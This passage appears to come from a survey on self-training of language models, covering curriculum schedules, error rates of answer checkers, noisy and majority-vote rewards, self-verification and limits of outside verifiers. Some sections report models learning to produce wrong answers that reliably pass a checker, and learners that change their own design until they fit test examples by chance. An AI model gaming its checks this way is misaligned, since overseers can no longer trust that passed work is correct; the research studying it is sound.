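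The experiments support the preference for moderate steps. When Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had to find the length of the shortest path through a network, the easy-to-hard schedule usually began to do better at 2,000 to 3,000 questions per round. On ten topics from DeepMind Mathematics, Qwen3-8B trained on schedules ranging from a constant mixture to one difficulty level per round. An intermediate schedule was best on nine topics, beating the mixture by 0.3 to 17.1 percentage points. Training on one level at a time did worse than the mixture on four topics. These gains are for the best schedule on each topic, which nobody could identify without test results, and the paper left out topics where the schedule made little difference.

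### When the checker makes mistakes

So far we have assumed a perfect check. Suppose instead that a solver answers a question correctly 20% of the time, and a checker passes 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Right answers that pass make up 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% of all responses, and wrong ones that pass make up 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%. About 69% (18/26) of the answers that pass are therefore right.

The same checker is less useful with a weaker solver. If only 2% of the solver's answers are right, 16% of the answers that pass the checker are right. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives this dependence from Bayes' theorem and warns that drawing many samples can make the effect worse on hard problems. If the solver never finds the right answer, the chance that at least one wrong answer passes is 34% with four samples and 99.9% with 64.

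The effect of further rounds depends on whether the checker repeats the same errors. If its errors are random, each ideal round multiplies the odds of a right answer by 0.9/0.1 = 9, so accuracy rises from 20% to 69%, then 95%, then above 99%. But if the checker always passes the same wrong answers and rejects the same right ones, every answer that survives the first round also survives the second, and accuracy stays at 69% in all later rounds.

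Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and found a similar difference in practice. Random errors mostly slow learning, while wrong answers that reliably pass the check can halt progress or cause collapse if a model can learn to produce them. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 with rewards reversed on 40% of questions, and reached 75.9% without errors. It learned nothing when rewards were reversed on half the questions. Tolerance varies by model, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%.

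Error rates also depend on the type of checker. On MATH-500, a rule that compared final answers rejected 10.4% of correct responses and passed no wrong ones. A language model used as the checker rejected 16.2% of correct responses and passed 33.6% of wrong ones. If a solver were right 20% of the time, all the responses passed by the rule would be correct, but only 38% of those passed by the language model would be.

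A majority vote can look accurate by this standard even when most of its answers are wrong. In one experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, only 37% of the initial majority answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were correct because most wrong answers did not match the wrong majority. The incorrect rewards favoured the model's most common mistakes, and this can contribute to the collapse described earlier.

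*NOVA* (2026) shows that when a loop searches for new results, even a good checker with a fixed false-positive rate accepts mostly invalid ones once valid discoveries become rare. For example, if 0.5% of candidates are new and valid, and a checker accepts 90% of those and 1% of invalid candidates, about 69% of the accepted results are invalid.

### Can a model check its own work?

A model could check its own answers if it judged answers better than it produced them. Wang and colleagues credit Song and colleagues with introducing the gap between these two abilities, called the generation-verification gap, in 2024, and note that some researchers attribute declines in self-training to this gap closing.

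In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. Every model could recognise a fact before it could recall it, and this gap usually closed with further training. Later training on unrelated facts damaged recall much more than recognition.

Davidson and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, using share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. When the training data contained very little coverage of a fact, the models could neither recall nor check it. With more coverage they could check it but not recall it, and with extensive coverage they could do both. Self-checking is therefore most useful for facts with intermediate coverage. It adds no information about the target, since the knowledge is already in the weights, but it can make that knowledge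 easier to use.

In the experiments, the models also made a systematic error when checking answers. After further training replaced the answer to a factual question, they gave only the new answer but often confirmed both the old and new answers as correct. A self-check would therefore keep passing the outdated answer.

For many mathematical problems, checking a solution takes far less computation than finding one, so a model could remain better at checking than at solving however much it has learned. But self-checking may get harder as the solver improves. Gupta and Joshi report that one checker without access to correct answers rejected 68% of a weak solver's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger solver's. It also rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

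### Removing the ceiling or moving it

Li and colleagues argue that proof checkers, program tests and other stable outside signals allow sustained improvement, because each verdict can add information the model lacks. Zenil and colleagues make a similar argument about self-play in chess, where a program can generate all its own games but the rules still decide who wins. Li and colleagues cite SATLUTION, which used language models to propose programs for solving logic problems and measured how well they ran. Its programs outperformed the human-designed winners of the field's main competition. SATLUTION did not retrain its models, so it is evidence for outside checking combined with search more than for self-training.

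The outside signal need not make up a large share of the data. In a simple model by Zenil and colleagues, each new distribution mixes the correct distribution with the model's current one. If the correct distribution's share is 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, the initial error still shrinks toward zero. If the share falls as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the initial error remains forever.

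The opposing view is that a verifier replaces the model's limit on accuracy with its own. Yi, Liu and colleagues studied this in linear regression in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025). Their verifier has its own estimate of the true coefficients and accepts data points close enough to that estimate's predictions. Filtering can reduce error at first, but with repeated retraining the model converges to the verifier's estimate. If the true slope is 2 and the verifier's estimate is 2.1, a model that starts at 3 will improve, while one that starts at 2.02 will end up worse. A stricter verifier changes how fast the model converges, but the model still converges to the verifier's estimate.

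An exact proof checker has no such bias about whether a proof is valid, but Gupta and Joshi point out that Lean, a widely used checker, certifies only the formal statement. If someone mistranslates a problem into that statement, a valid proof can answer the wrong question. An audit of five formal benchmarks produced 4,833 findings, including some statements that were trivially true and others that were impossible to prove. Formal checks can still be very useful. When the majority answer earned a reward only if a Lean proof confirmed it, three models performed about as well on average as they did when trained with correct answers, in one case scoring 35.40 against 35.56.

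When people can state a target exactly, a sound check removes the limit set by the base model's own judgments. But the solver must still produce something that passes. If one response in a million is correct, even a perfect check provides only about 0.00002 bits per verdict, because nearly every verdict is a predictable rejection.

A check based on a finite set of test examples can also fail if the learner can change its own design. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, prove that guarantees of learning from limited data still hold after such changes only if the set of models the learner can reach stays bounded in complexity. For example, a learner that adds terms to a polynomial whenever its score improves could eventually fit the examples by chance. They would require each change to clearly improve performance on held-out examples and to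 keep complexity within a limit that depends on the amount of data.
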